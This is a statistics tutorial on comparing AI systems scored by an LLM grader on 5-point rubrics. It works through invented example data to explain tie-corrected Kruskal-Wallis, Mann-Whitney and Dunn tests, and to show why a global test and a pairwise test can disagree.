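# Testing 5-point rubric scores from model graders: when the global test is not significant but a pairwise difference is

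## How rank tests read 5-point scores from a model grader

A model grader, often called an LLM judge or an autograder, is a language model that assigns rubric scores to the outputs of other AI systems. Its prompt contains a question, one system's answer and a rubric that describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, and it returns one of those scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes model grading as the default way to evaluate everything from translation to dialogue, because it is fast and cheap and can be adapted to a new task by changing the prompt.

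A researcher who compares four systems this way has four sets of scores and must judge whether they differ by more than chance would produce. Rank tests, a common choice for this, use the order of the scores and ignore their numerical values. The Kruskal-Wallis test is a global test, meaning a single test of the hypothesis that all groups share the same score distribution. The Mann-Whitney test and Dunn's test are pairwise tests, which each compare two groups. Sometimes the global test is not significant but a pairwise test on the same scores is, and the researcher must decide what, if anything, to say about that pair. The calculations can be done by hand, but they depend on some unusual features of the scores.

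### Order without distance

Scores on a 5-point rubric are ordinal, meaning that their order matters but the steps between them need not be equal in size. Suppose that 3 means "partly correct", 4 means "correct with a small omission" and 5 means "correct and complete". Most readers would put a much bigger gap between 3 and 4 than between 4 and 5.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) offers one explanation for the unequal steps between scores. It assumes that the grader forms a continuous impression of quality and outputs the number of the band that impression falls into. The cut points between bands depend on the grader and its prompt, and they need not be evenly spaced. The impression can't be observed directly, so this is only a useful assumption, but it fits how rubrics work.

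Averages can mislead when the steps between scores are unequal. Suppose one system's answers all score 4, while another's score 3 half the time and 5 the other half, so both average 4. The first system is better if the step from 3 to 4 is three times as large as the step from 4 to 5, and the second is better if the sizes are reversed. We can't tell from the scores which is true. Umlauft (2018), in *How to analyze data in a factorial design?*, concludes that means are not suitable measures of effect for ordinal data. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that leaderboards which treat ordinal scores as evenly spaced can invert the effects they estimate, an error that more data does not fix.

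De Winter and Dodou (2010), in *Five-Point Likert Items*, compared the t test, which uses means, with the Mann-Whitney test on 5-point survey items. Both generally kept their false-positive rate near the intended 5%, so a t test on rubric scores will not usually find a difference where none exists. The problem is interpreting a difference in means once the test has found one.

A further reason to distrust a model grader's numerals is that they can depend on the scale it is given. Li and colleagues had six models score 5,497 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed, and rescaled the scores to a common range. If each model's numerals had reflected one underlying measurement, its scores would have agreed almost perfectly across the three scales. Agreement was high on the more objective benchmarks but substantially lower on open-ended ones, where graders rated conversation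 or summaries, and the drop was largest for the weaker models.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) changed the labels more drastically, by renumbering the rubric levels in reverse while keeping their descriptions. The reversed rubric's scores, mapped back to the original numbers, did not match the original scores better than a plain repeat by the same grader did in any of the 35 combinations of grader and benchmark. No grader was fully immune to the change. Some of a score therefore comes from the digit and not from the description beside it. A rank test does not remove that influence, but it avoids the further assumption that the digits measure the distance between levels.

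### Ties, and scores that crowd together

When a grader scores dozens of answers on a 5-point scale, most answers tie, meaning they have the same score as many others. In pointwise scoring (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*), the grader sees one answer at a time, so it cannot break ties by comparing answers.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how common ties are. They had 12 models separately score two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, one that GPT-4 had preferred and one that it had rejected. They counted agreement with GPT-4 both strictly, where the preferred answer had to score higher, and leniently, where a tie also counted. The difference between the two figures is the share of ties. On the 1 to 5 scale, Llama 3 70B had the lowest share of the 12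 models, at 42.5% (50.1% strict and 92.6% lenient agreement), while InternLM2.5 20B tied on 69% of the pairs. On a 1 to 10 scale, the shares were lower but still ran from about 23% to 48%.

Finer scales do not reliably reduce ties. On a 9-point scale, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o tied on 17% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B on 35%. On a 99-point scale, Llama's share fell to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose slightly to 20%. A tie is also weak evidence that two answers are equally good, because the grader's probabilities for each possible score can still slightly favor one of them. Wang and colleagues broke ties by comparing the average scores weighted by these probabilities. For GPT-4o on the 9-point scale, this method picked the answer that humans preferred 72% of the time.

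Coarse scales remain popular because graders agree more often when using them. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark about when language models should disregard stored memories, tested rubrics of 5 to 10 points on 30 samples with three graders, and chose 5 points because it gave the highest exact agreement and the lowest relative spread. Part of that advantage arises because two graders choosing among fewer options match more often by chance. A coarser scale also produces more tied scores.

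The scores also tend to crowd into one part of the scale, often the top. Girrbach and colleagues found that several graders gave even rejected answers averages between 7 and 8 out of 10, and they attribute this to most answers looking good in isolation. The crowding depends on the grader. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), the two Qwen3 models put most of their scores for attempted solutions of research-level mathematics problems near 10 out of 10, while the two GPT-OSS models spread theirs over much of the scale. The crowding can also depend on what is being graded. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), the rubric dimension for obeying company policy had the highest scores and, for most graders, the smallest spread. The systems seldom broke policy, so an accurate grader should give mostly 5s on that dimension.

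Some graders give mostly middle scores instead. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models avoided the extreme scores, and examines the same pattern in clinical scoring. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 graders on essays marked from 0 to 1,000. Only one was more lenient than the human markers. On average, the graders scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human markers and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Graders of either type put many answers into one or two categories, and a rank test gets no information from comparing answers in the same category. No rank test can show whether the grader's scores are right.

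### What the tests can get wrong

A test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that there is no difference. The global null hypothesis for four systems is that all four have the same score distribution, so a score of 1 is equally likely from each system, and likewise for 2 through 5. A pairwise null hypothesis is the same statement about just two of the systems. Four systems make six pairs, and if any of the six pairwise nulls is false, the global null is false too.

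*Permutation tests for experimental data* (Holt and Sullivan, 2023) defines the p-value as the probability of getting a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. A small p-value means that the data would be surprising if there were no differences. It is not the probability that the null is true. Most researchers conventionally reject the null and call the result significant when p is below 0.05, so a well-calibrated test produces a false positive about one time in twenty when the null is true.

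Each of the six pairwise tests can produce a false positive, and there are two standard error rates for a set of tests. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the set. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. A procedure that limits the familywise error rate also limits the false discovery rate, but one that limits only the false discovery rate allows a few false positives when many results are significant.

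### The four-system example

The following scores are invented. Four systems, A to D, each produced 30 answers, and one model grader scored each answer once from 1 to 5. The calculation treats the 120 answers as independent, but in real evaluations they often are not, because all the systems answer the same questions.

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
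| A | 2 | 5 | 11 | 9 | 3 | 30 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 30 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 30 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
| All four | 4 | 13 | 36 | 44 | 23 | 120 |
| Midrank | 2.5 | 11 | 35.5 | 75.5 | 109 | |

D looks best and A worst, with B and C identical and in between. The Kruskal-Wallis test first sorts all 120 answers together from lowest score to highest and numbers them 1 to 120. The four 1s take places 1 to 4. Because they are tied, each gets the average of those places, 2.5, called a midrank. The thirteen 2s take places 5 to 17, so each gets 11. The 3s, 4s and 5s get 35.5, 75.5 and 109 in the same way.

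The next step is to average each system's ranks. A's ranks sum to 2 × 2.5 + 5 × 11 + 11 × 35.5 + 9 × 75.5 + 3 × 109 = 1,457, and dividing by 30 gives a mean rank of 48.6. The mean rank is 61.3 for both B and C, and 70.8 for D. If the systems were alike, all four mean ranks would be close to the average of all 120 ranks, which is (120 + 1)/2 = 60.5.

The statistic, H, adds up how far they stray from it:

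$$H = \frac{12}{N(N+1)} \sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i \left(\bar{R}_i - \frac{N+1}{2}\right)^2$$

Here N is the total number of answers, k the number of systems, nᵢ the number of answers from system i, and R̄ᵢ its mean rank. The textbook *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) gives an equivalent version that uses rank sums. In the example, A's mean rank is 11.9 below the middle, D's is 10.3 above it, and B's and C's are each 0.8 above it. The squared differences are 142.4 for A, 106.1 for D, and 0.7 each for B and C. Multiplying their sum by 30 and by 12/(120 × 121) gives H = 6.19. Nearly all of this comes from A and D, but the test compares H with a threshold that allows for differences among all four systems.

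That figure needs a correction, because the factor in front of the sum assumes that no answers are tied. The factor comes from the variance of the whole numbers from 1 to N, which is N(N+1)/12, or 1,210 for 120 answers. Midranks are less spread out than whole ranks. Replacing 1, 2, 3 and 4 by four copies of 2.5 leaves the average alone and removes the variation within the group. The correction divides H by a number smaller than 1:

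$$H_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{H}{1 - \dfrac{\sum (t^3 - t)}{N^3 - N}}$$

where t is the number of answers tied at a given score and the sum runs over the five scores. The example has t = 4, 13, 36, 44 and 23, so the sum is 60 + 2,184 + 46,620 + 85,140 + 12,144 = 146,148. Dividing by 120³ − 120 = 1,727,880 gives 0.085, the denominator becomes 0.915, and H rises from 6.19 to 6.77. An equivalent route puts the variance of the midranks themselves, 1,107.7, in place of 1,210.

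*A Generalized Kruskal-Wallis Test Incorporating Group Uncertainty* (2012) notes that the correction for ties is often negligible unless the data contain an excessive number of them. Rubric scores do contain many ties, so the correction matters for them. Common statistical packages apply it automatically, but a hand-written script based on the textbook formula may not.

If the global null is true and the groups are not too small, H approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Four systems give 3 degrees of freedom, so H must exceed 7.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The global test does not reject the null with the corrected H of 6.77 (p = 0.080) or without the correction (p = 0.10).

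### The same scores, two systems at a time

The Mann-Whitney test of A against D leaves out B and C and ranks the remaining 60 answers again. Their scores are two 1s, seven 2s, eighteen 3s, twenty-two 4s and eleven 5s, with midranks of 1.5, 6, 18.5, 38.5 and 55. D's ranks add up to 1,082. Subtracting 465, the smallest sum that 30 answers could have (30 × 31/2), gives the Mann-Whitney statistic, U = 617.

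U has a plain meaning. Pair every answer from D with every answer from A, which makes 900 pairings. D's answer has the higher score in 503 of them, A's has the higher score in 169, and 228 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives D 503 + 114 = 617. Two equal systems would get about 450 each. To turn the excess into a p-value the test divides it by its standard deviation, again with an allowance for ties:

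$$z = \frac{U - n_1 n_2/2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{n_1 n_2}{12}\left[(m+1) - \dfrac{\sum (t^3 - t)}{m(m-1)}\right]}}, \qquad m = n_1 + n_2$$

The numerator is 617 − 450 = 167 and the denominator is 64.7, so z = 2.58 and, counting both directions, p = 0.010.

Dunn's test keeps the ranks from the full line of 120. It divides the gap between two mean ranks by a standard error built from the pooled variance of all the midranks, the 1,107.7 that appeared in the tie correction:

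$$z = \frac{\bar{R}_D - \bar{R}_A}{\sqrt{s^2 \left(\dfrac{1}{n_A} + \dfrac{1}{n_D}\right)}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{N(N+1)}{12} - \frac{\sum (t^3 - t)}{12(N-1)}$$

The gap is 70.8 − 48.6 = 22.2, the standard error is 8.59, and z = 2.59, which again gives p = 0.010. The results for the remaining pairs are below, not adjusted for running six tests.

| Pair | Gap in mean rank | Mann-Whitney z | Mann-Whitney p | Dunn z | Dunn p |
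|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 22.2 | 2.58 | 0.010 | 2.59 | 0.010 |
| A and B, A and C | 12.8 | 1.47 | 0.14 | 1.48 | 0.14 |
| B and D, C and D | 9.5 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

So the global test gives p = 0.080 and one pair out of six gives p = 0.010.

There is a minor dispute over which pairwise test to use after Kruskal-Wallis. The Analysis Factor's tutorial *A Post-hoc Test for Kruskal-Wallis* argues for Dunn's test because Mann-Whitney computes new ranks for each pair and so in effect analyses different data from the global test. That is a fair point about consistency, but Dunn's test ranks all the systems' scores together, so its p-value for A against D depends on how B and C scored. Adding a fifth system could change that p-value even if A's and D's scores stayed the same, whereas the Mann-Whitney result for A and D would not change.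 In the four-system example, the choice makes no practical difference.

### What a Kruskal-Wallis result is about

Kruskal-Wallis is usually not a comparison of medians for rubric scores, though many introductions describe it that way. *Statistics decrypted*, a review of statistical practice, points out that the Mann-Whitney test responds to both location and shape, so it can give a significant result for two groups with identical medians. Mann-Whitney can be read as a test of medians only if the groups' distributions have the same shape, and the review attaches the same condition to Kruskal-Wallis.

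The Mann-Whitney test can detect a difference between two systems with the same median score. In an invented example, one system produces 14 answers that score 3 and 16 that score 4, and the other produces 16 that score 4 and 14 that score 5. Both medians are 4, but the test gives z = 5.2 and a p-value far below 0.001. This result is justified because, when an answer from each system is paired, the second system's score is never lower and is usually higher. The median misses many such differences because it can take only a few values on a 5-point scale.

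The equal-shape condition is also hard to meet on a 5-point scale. If one system's score distribution is a copy of another's shifted up by one point, the lower system cannot have any 5s, because they would become 6s. When most scores are already near the top, an improvement concentrates more of them at 5 and changes the distribution's shape.

The tests can also miss real differences. Suppose that one system scores 3 on all of its 30 answers and another scores 1 on half and 5 on the other half. The null hypothesis of equal distributions is false, but each system wins half of the pairings, so the mean ranks are equal and H is zero. H would still be zero with more answers in the same proportions. Kruskal-Wallis is sensitive to one group tending to outscore the others, and mostly insensitive to differences in spread alone. *Nonparametric Edge Detection in Speckled Imagery* (2012), an image processing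 paper that uses the test, states the alternative hypothesis in about the right terms, that some of the populations tend to yield larger values than the rest.

Differences in spread can also distort a rank test, in a way that is harder to notice. Umlauft lists Kruskal-Wallis among the methods for groups with equal variances, and Holt and Sullivan warn that a test aimed only at location may fail to keep its false-positive rate when groups differ in variance or shape as well as location. Comparing an erratic system with a steady one can therefore make the test unreliable for judging which is better overall. The careful reading of a significant result on rubric scores is that at least one system tends to score higher than another, and the table of counts will show whether the systems also differ in spread.

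### When to trust the chi-square p-value

The p-value of 0.080 came from a chi-square approximation. The chi-square curve is smooth, but H computed from tied scores can take only certain values, and the curve fits badly when ties leave very few of them. SAS's manual for its rank tests, *The NPAR1WAY Procedure*, cautions that such approximations may be unreliable when the data are sparse, skewed or heavily tied. Scores from a grader that gives nearly everything a 5 can be all three.

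In another invented case with the same design, four systems and 30 answers each, the grader gives 117 answers a 5 and three answers a 4, and all three 4s belong to the same system. The uncorrected H is 0.67, with a p-value of 0.88. The tie correction raises H to 9.15, and the chi-square approximation then gives p = 0.027, which looks significant. The exact p-value is 0.058. If the systems do not differ, the three 4s fall among the 120 answers at random, and the probability that the second and third land in the same system as the first is 29/119 × 28/118 = 0.058. No other split of the 4s between systems gives as large an H, so this probability is the p-value. Even with 30 answers per system, the approximate p-value is about half the exact one and falls on the other side of 0.05.

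The accuracy of the chi-square approximation depends on whether enough answers lie outside the largest group of ties for every system to have a good share of them, so the number of answers per system is a poor guide on its own. In the four-system example, the largest group is the 44 answers that scored 4. The other 76 are spread over four scores, about 19 per system, and the design is balanced, so the approximation should be close. Three answers outside the largest group would clearly be too few. There is no agreed cut-off between these cases, but a researcher who is unsure can compute a p-value that does not need the approximation.

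The method is a permutation test. If the global null is true, the system labels on the answers are arbitrary, so any reshuffling of them was as likely as the one that occurred. The researcher shuffles the labels, recomputes H, and repeats; the p-value is the share of shuffles that give an H at least as large as the observed one. Ties need no special treatment, because every shuffle contains the same ties. Holt and Sullivan give a small example with three market sessions under one treatment and four under another. The seven results can be assigned to the two treatments in 35 ways, and two of these give a difference as extreme as the observed one, so p = 2/35 = 0.057.

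With 120 answers in four equal groups there are about 10⁶⁹ assignments, so the test uses a random sample of them. SAS draws 10,000 by default, and Umlauft gives the option in R's coin package that does the same. Sampling adds a little noise to the p-value. If 10,000 shuffles of the four-system example gave an estimated p-value of 0.080, the 99% interval from the formula in the SAS manual would be roughly 0.073 to 0.087, clearly above 0.05. If the estimate were 0.051, it would be worth running more shuffles.

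The same approach works for a single pair. Neuhäuser and Ruxton (2024), in *A note on the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test and tied observations*, simulated small samples (10 against 10 in the balanced case) and created ties by rounding. At the 5% level, the normal approximation had false-positive rates of about 5% in the data rounded to one decimal place. At the 1% level it was somewhat too cautious, with rates of 0.7% to 1.0%, and the exact test came closer to 1%. Rounding produced far fewer ties than a 5-point rubric does, so the results are weak evidence about a grader that uses only two of the five scores.

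Neuhäuser and Ruxton mainly argue against the advice, still sometimes given, to delete tied observations before testing. In normally distributed data rounded to one decimal place, deletion left about 12 of the 20 observations, and the exact test's chance of detecting a shift of one standard deviation fell from 54% to 38%. In the four-system example, every answer shares its rubric score with at least three others, so deleting ties would leave no data. Neuhäuser and Ruxton also prefer midranks to breaking ties at random. With a grader's scores, random tie-breaking would create differences between answers that the grader scored the same.

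## Why the global test and a pairwise test can disagree

In the four-system example, the Kruskal-Wallis test gives p = 0.080 and the comparison of A with D gives p = 0.010, from the same scores. Such disagreements usually occur because the two tests have different thresholds. In some data, the tests also rank the answers differently, or one of them does not account for some aspect of how the researcher collected the scores. The two p-values can then be much further apart than they are here.

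### H combines all the pairs

When every system has the same number of answers, there is a simple link between Kruskal-Wallis and Dunn's test:

$$H_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{2}{k} \sum_{i<j} z_{ij}^2$$

The sum runs over all pairs of systems, and each z is the Dunn z for that pair. In the four-system example, the squared values are 6.69 for A and D, 2.20 for A and B, 2.20 for A and C, 1.22 for B and D, 1.22 for C and D, and 0 for B and C. They add up to 13.53, and half of that is 6.77, the H from before. *Comparing Three Groups* (Goeman and Solari, 2021) gives the same identity for the F test, the counterpart of Kruskal-Wallis for comparing means.

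H is never smaller than the largest squared z. Let d be the gap between the highest and lowest mean ranks. The average of all the ranks lies between these two, so if it is a distance a from one, it is d − a from the other. The sum of the two squared distances is smallest when a is half of d, where it equals d²/2. Multiplying d²/2 by the number of answers per system and dividing by the variance of the midranks gives the squared Dunn z for those two systems. The other systems can only add to H, so H equals the largest squared z only when their mean ranks are all midway between the two extremes. In the example, B and C are nearly midway, so H (6.77) is barely above the squared z for A and D (6.69). The inequality also holds when the groups have different sizes.

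H is therefore always at least as large as the squared z of any pair, but its significance threshold is much higher. At the 5% level, an uncorrected pairwise test is significant when z exceeds 1.96, or squared z exceeds 3.84. With four systems, H must exceed 7.81. H includes the chance differences among all four systems, so if the systems do not differ, it averages about 3, while a squared z averages about 1. A pair whose z lies between 1.96 and 2.80 (the square root of 7.81) can be significant on its own while the global test is not, if the other systems lie near the middle. The pair A and D, with z = 2.59, is an example.

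The global test and a pairwise test can disagree by chance alone. Goeman and Solari calculate that, with three groups of ten and no real differences, running the global test and all three pairwise tests at the 5% level gives at least one false positive in 13% of experiments. The global test is significant in 5% of experiments. In another 8%, at least one pairwise test is significant but the global test is not.

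Correcting the pairwise tests for multiple testing often removes the disagreement. In *Kruskal Wallis (all groups) is non-significant*, a question on the support forum for the microbiome software QIIME 2, ShawneeK described a global test that was not significant and pairwise tests that separated one group from two of the others. The reply pointed out that none of the pairwise results stayed significant after correction. *Post-hoc paradoxes* (2025), a mailing to researchers from a University of Geneva staff statistician, makes the same point about such cases in general. The same happens in the four-system example, where the Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by six, the number of tests, and raises the p-value for A against D from 0.010 to 0.06.

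### Thresholds after correction

Even after correction, a pairwise test can have a lower threshold than the global test. The table compares the two thresholds for equal groups at the 5% level. The third column gives the Dunn z that a pair needs for the global test to reject when all the other systems sit midway between that pair, which is the arrangement that requires the largest z. The last column gives the z needed when one system stands apart and all the others are identical.

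| Systems | Pairs | z needed for the global test, others midway | z needed for a Bonferroni-corrected pair | z needed for the global test, one system apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.45 | 2.39 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.80 | 2.64 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.08 | 2.81 | 2.44 |
| 6 | 15 | 3.33 | 2.94 | 2.58 |
| 8 | 28 | 3.75 | 3.12 | 2.84 |

When the other systems sit midway between the two in a pair, the pair needs a smaller z to pass the Bonferroni correction than to make the global test reject, in every row. With three systems the difference is trivial, 2.39 against 2.45. With eight, the thresholds are 3.12 and 3.75, which correspond to p-values of 0.0018 and 0.00018. A researcher who compares eight systems, of which six are about equal, one is better and one is worse, can easily find a pair that differs significantly after a strict correction even though the global test is not significant.

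The global test detects a single weak system among otherwise similar ones more easily than corrected pairwise tests do. If three of four systems are tied, the three pairs that include the fourth system have the same large z, and the other three pairs have a z of zero. With four systems, H is half the sum of the squared z values, so here it equals 1.5 times the square of the large z. The global test is therefore significant when that z reaches 2.28, while the corrected pairwise test needs 2.64. Neither method is stricter than the other for all data.

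Romano, Shaikh and Wolf (2011), in *Consonance and the Closure Method in Multiple Testing*, show the geometry for the simplest case, where two independent z values are plotted as a point on a plane. A test based on the sum of their squares rejects when the point falls outside a circle with a radius of 2.45. A test based on the larger absolute value rejects when the point falls outside a square whose sides are 2.24 from the centre. If one value is 2.3 and the other is 0, the point is outside the square but inside the circle, so only the second test rejects. The cutoff for the sum of squares allows for contributions from both values, but here one of them contributes nothing.

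Both thresholds are valid because both tests have at most a 5% chance of a false positive when no systems differ (approximately, for rank tests on tied scores). The tests can disagree because they are sensitive to different patterns in the scores.

### One answer can open or close the gap

With four systems, a pairwise difference can be significant after correction while the global test is not, but only in a narrow range. When the other two systems score midway between the pair, the pair's z must be between 2.64 and 2.80. The four-system example is just below this range, and changing one score moves it inside.

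Suppose the grader had given one of D's answers a 3 instead of a 2. D's counts would then be 0, 1, 8, 13 and 8, with the scores of A, B and C unchanged. Changing D's other 2 to a 3 as well gives the last row below.

| D's scores | H | Global p | A against D, Mann-Whitney z | Bonferroni-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.77 | 0.080 | 2.58 | 0.059 |
| One answer moved from 2 to 3 | 7.33 | 0.062 | 2.71 | 0.040 |
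| Two answers moved from 2 to 3 | 7.92 | 0.048 | 2.84 | 0.027 |

In the original data, neither result is significant after correction. Changing one answer's score by a point makes the pairwise difference significant but not the global test, and changing a second makes both significant. A difference of one or two points out of several hundred therefore separates three different write-ups, and a model grader can easily change a borderline score by a point when a researcher runs it again. All three datasets contain about the same evidence that D outscores A, so each should leave a reader with about the same belief.

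When A and D are the only pair that differs significantly, the results can look inconsistent. If their score distributions do differ, B can't match both, so B must differ from A or from D, yet none of the tests on B is significant. Goeman and Solari call a result like this paradoxical, but it is not a contradiction, because a test that fails to reject has not shown that two systems are equal. The data are enough to separate the two ends of the ordering but not to place B and C.

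### Joint and separate ranking

The squared z from Dunn's test cannot exceed H because Dunn's test uses the same ranks as Kruskal-Wallis. Mann-Whitney ranks each pair separately, so its squared z can exceed H. The choice between the two pairwise tests hardly matters in the four-system example, but it matters more when the other systems are unusual.

The next table keeps A's and D's scores and replaces B and C with two other invented systems. Its p-values are uncorrected.

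| The other two systems | Dunn z, A against D | Dunn p | Mann-Whitney p |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C as before | 2.59 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Two systems that always score 3 | 3.30 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Two systems that always score 1 | 1.58 | 0.11 | 0.010 |

When the other systems always score 3, their 60 answers fill the middle of the ranking and push answers that scored 1 or 2 further from those that scored 4 or 5. A has more of the low scores and D more of the high ones, so the gap between their mean ranks grows. When the other systems always score 1, nearly all of A's and D's answers rank together at the top. The gap between A and D shrinks from 22.2 to 13.1, but the standard error falls only from 8.6 to 8.3, because it now mostly reflects the distance between the two weak systems and the two better ones. Dunn's p-value for the same 60 scores from A and D ranges from 0.001 to 0.11 depending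 on which other systems the researcher includes.

*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) examines this problem for the Friedman test, a global test for matched data, where every system attempts the same tasks. The test ranks the systems within each task and compares their average ranks. The usual pairwise follow-up divides the difference between two average ranks by a standard error that depends only on the numbers of systems and tasks.

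Benavoli and colleagues' first example compares two classifiers, A and B, on 20 datasets. B is better on the first ten and A on the other ten, by the same margin each time, so comparing the two alone gives p = 1. They then add three more classifiers, C, D and E. On the first ten datasets, all three fall between A and B. On the other ten, D and E beat both. B now ranks four places above A on the first ten datasets but only one place below A on the other ten, so the average ranks are 2 for A and 3.5 for B. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the Bonferroni threshold of 1.4, so the difference between A and B is significant.

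The reverse also happens. In a second example, B is truly better than A by 1.5 standard deviations, and the comparison includes three much stronger systems. With 20 datasets, the sign test, which counts how often each of the two wins, detects the difference 94% of the time. The test on average ranks detects it 4.6% of the time, although A and B rank next to each other in both analyses and the gap between them is the same. That test's standard error formula assumes that all orders of the five systems are equally likely, which makes the variance five times as large as for two systems.

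Benavoli and colleagues found the same instability in real results. They compared seven classifiers on 54 datasets and looked at one pair, naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes. Depending on which two other classifiers were in the comparison, z for this pair could be 3.06 or 2.46, on either side of the Bonferroni threshold of 2.64. The difference was significant for seven of the ten possible choices. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the results of the two classifiers being compared, gave p = 0.0002 every time.

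Their warning about new systems applies to model evaluation. Suppose a team tests its system alongside several weaker versions of it and one competitor. When the competitor wins a task, it ranks one place above the team's system. When the team's system wins, all of the weaker versions can rank between it and the competitor, which makes the team's wins look larger than its losses.

Most of this also applies to Kruskal-Wallis and Dunn's test. In both settings, the result for a pair depends on the other systems, as the replacement of B and C shows. Dunn's standard error grows as systems are added, because it rises with the total number of answers. If the added systems have score distributions similar to those of the pair, the gap in mean rank grows in about the same proportion, so z stays about the same. The dependence on other systems is a serious problem only when the added systems score far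 above or below the pair, or concentrate their scores in one category.

Older papers treat the choice between joint and separate ranking as less important. Dunn (1964), in *Multiple Comparisons Using Rank Sums*, proposed joint ranking partly because it reduced hand calculation. Her example, the occupations of 383 hospital patients on a seven-level scale, gave z = −2.02 with joint ranking and −2.06 with separate ranking. For four ordered groups of equal size that do not overlap at all, her formulas show that separate ranking is better at detecting differences between neighboring groups, and joint ranking is better for groups two or more places apart. Koziol and Reid (1977), in *On the Asymptotic Equivalence of Two Ranking Methods*, proved that the two methods agree in large samples under mild conditions.

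Researchers still disagree about which to use. Dinno (2015), in *Nonparametric pairwise multiple comparisons in independent groups using Dunn's test*, makes the same argument for Dunn's test as The Analysis Factor's tutorial. Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two systems being compared, with a correction for the number of pairs. They add that tests on average ranks can fail to limit the familywise error rate when one system differs and the rest are equal. Their argument is stronger for a claim about two particular systems, because the answer to whether D outscores A should not change when the researcher also tests a very bad system.

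### Three systems that beat each other in a circle

A weakness of separate ranking is that its results can be circular, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. All three pairwise tests can then be significant while the global test is not.

Suppose three invented systems have 100 answers each. X always scores 3. Y scores 2 on 60 answers and 5 on 40. Z scores 1 on 40 answers and 4 on 60. If answers are paired at random, X beats Y 60% of the time, because Y scores 2 that often. Z beats X 60% of the time, because Z scores 4 that often. Y beats Z 64% of the time, because Y's 5s always win (40%) and its 2s beat Z's 1s (24%).

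| Pair | Winner's share | Mann-Whitney z | Bonferroni-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X, 60% | 2.67 | 0.023 |
| Y against Z | Y, 64% | 3.55 | 0.001 |
| Z against X | Z, 60% | 2.67 | 0.023 |

All three pairwise differences remain significant after Bonferroni correction. In the joint ranking, the mean ranks are 150.5 for X, 154.5 for Y and 146.5 for Z, all close to the overall average of 150.5, so H = 0.45 and p = 0.80. Ten times as many answers in the same proportions would raise the three pairwise z values to about 8 or 11, but H only to about 4.5, which is still not significant (p = 0.10). No pair is significant under Dunn's test either. The largest z is 0.67, for Y against Z, and its square equals H (0.45) because X's mean rank is exactly midway between theirs.

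*Success-Odds* (2020) explains that Kruskal-Wallis can miss a pairwise difference because it in effect compares each system with a mixture of all of them. X loses to Z as often as it beats Y, so it wins half the time against the mixture. Y wins 51% of the time and Z wins 49%. The wins and losses nearly cancel, so the test has almost nothing to detect. Brown and Hettmansperger (2002), in *Kruskal–Wallis, Multiple Comparisons and Efron Dice*, split the pairwise comparisons into a part that fits an ordering and a part that runs in a circle, and show that Kruskal-Wallis uses only the first part.

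The example is artificial and the pattern is rare. Demler and Demler (2023), in *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio*, give a nearly identical case on scores from 1 to 5 and describe the limits on such circles. With three groups, the winning shares can't all exceed 61.8%, so the three results in a circle can't all be lopsided. Circles are also impossible when all the distributions are symmetric, or when they are copies of one another shifted up or down. Demler and Demler found a circle in survival times among the four arms of a real clinical trial with 25,371 participants, but each arm's advantage over the next was very small.

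Researchers can often rule out a circle by comparing the share of each system's answers at or above each score. If one system's share is at least as large as another's at every score, the second system can't beat it in a pairwise comparison. When this puts all the systems in order, no circle is possible. In the four-system example, the numbers of answers scoring 4 or 5 are 12 for A, 17 each for B and C, and 21 for D, and the same order holds at every other cut-off. A researcher who finds a circle should report it as a difference in the shape of the scores. X is steady, while Y is usually poor but sometimes excellent, so which is better depends on what a user needs.

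### Tests that do not fit the data or each other

Sometimes the global and pairwise tests disagree because they treat the data differently. In model evaluation, the most common mismatch is a global test that treats the answers as independent, such as Kruskal-Wallis, followed by pairwise tests that match them by question. When every system answers the same questions, their scores usually rise and fall together, because a hard question is hard for all of them. The paired tests remove that shared variation and Kruskal-Wallis does not, so a paired test can detect a difference that the global test misses.

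In the four-system example, suppose that the counts stay the same but all four systems answered the same 30 questions, with their lowest scores on the same questions, and so on up to their highest. D then scores one point above A on 21 questions and ties with A on the other nine. The sign test ignores the ties and gives a two-sided p-value of about one in a million, because all 21 differences are in the same direction. Kruskal-Wallis still gives 0.080, because it uses only the counts.

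The apparent conflict between the p-values of one in a million and 0.080 comes from the choice of tests, not from the systems. The Friedman test, a global test that matches scores by question, gives a tie-corrected statistic of 42.4 and a p-value below 0.00000001. Real scores will be less regular than these, but any positive correlation across questions has an effect in the same direction. The remedy is to use a matched global test with matched pairwise tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) does this in a toolkit for evaluation scores that combines the Friedman test with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The fourth view below covers models that use the matching more fully.

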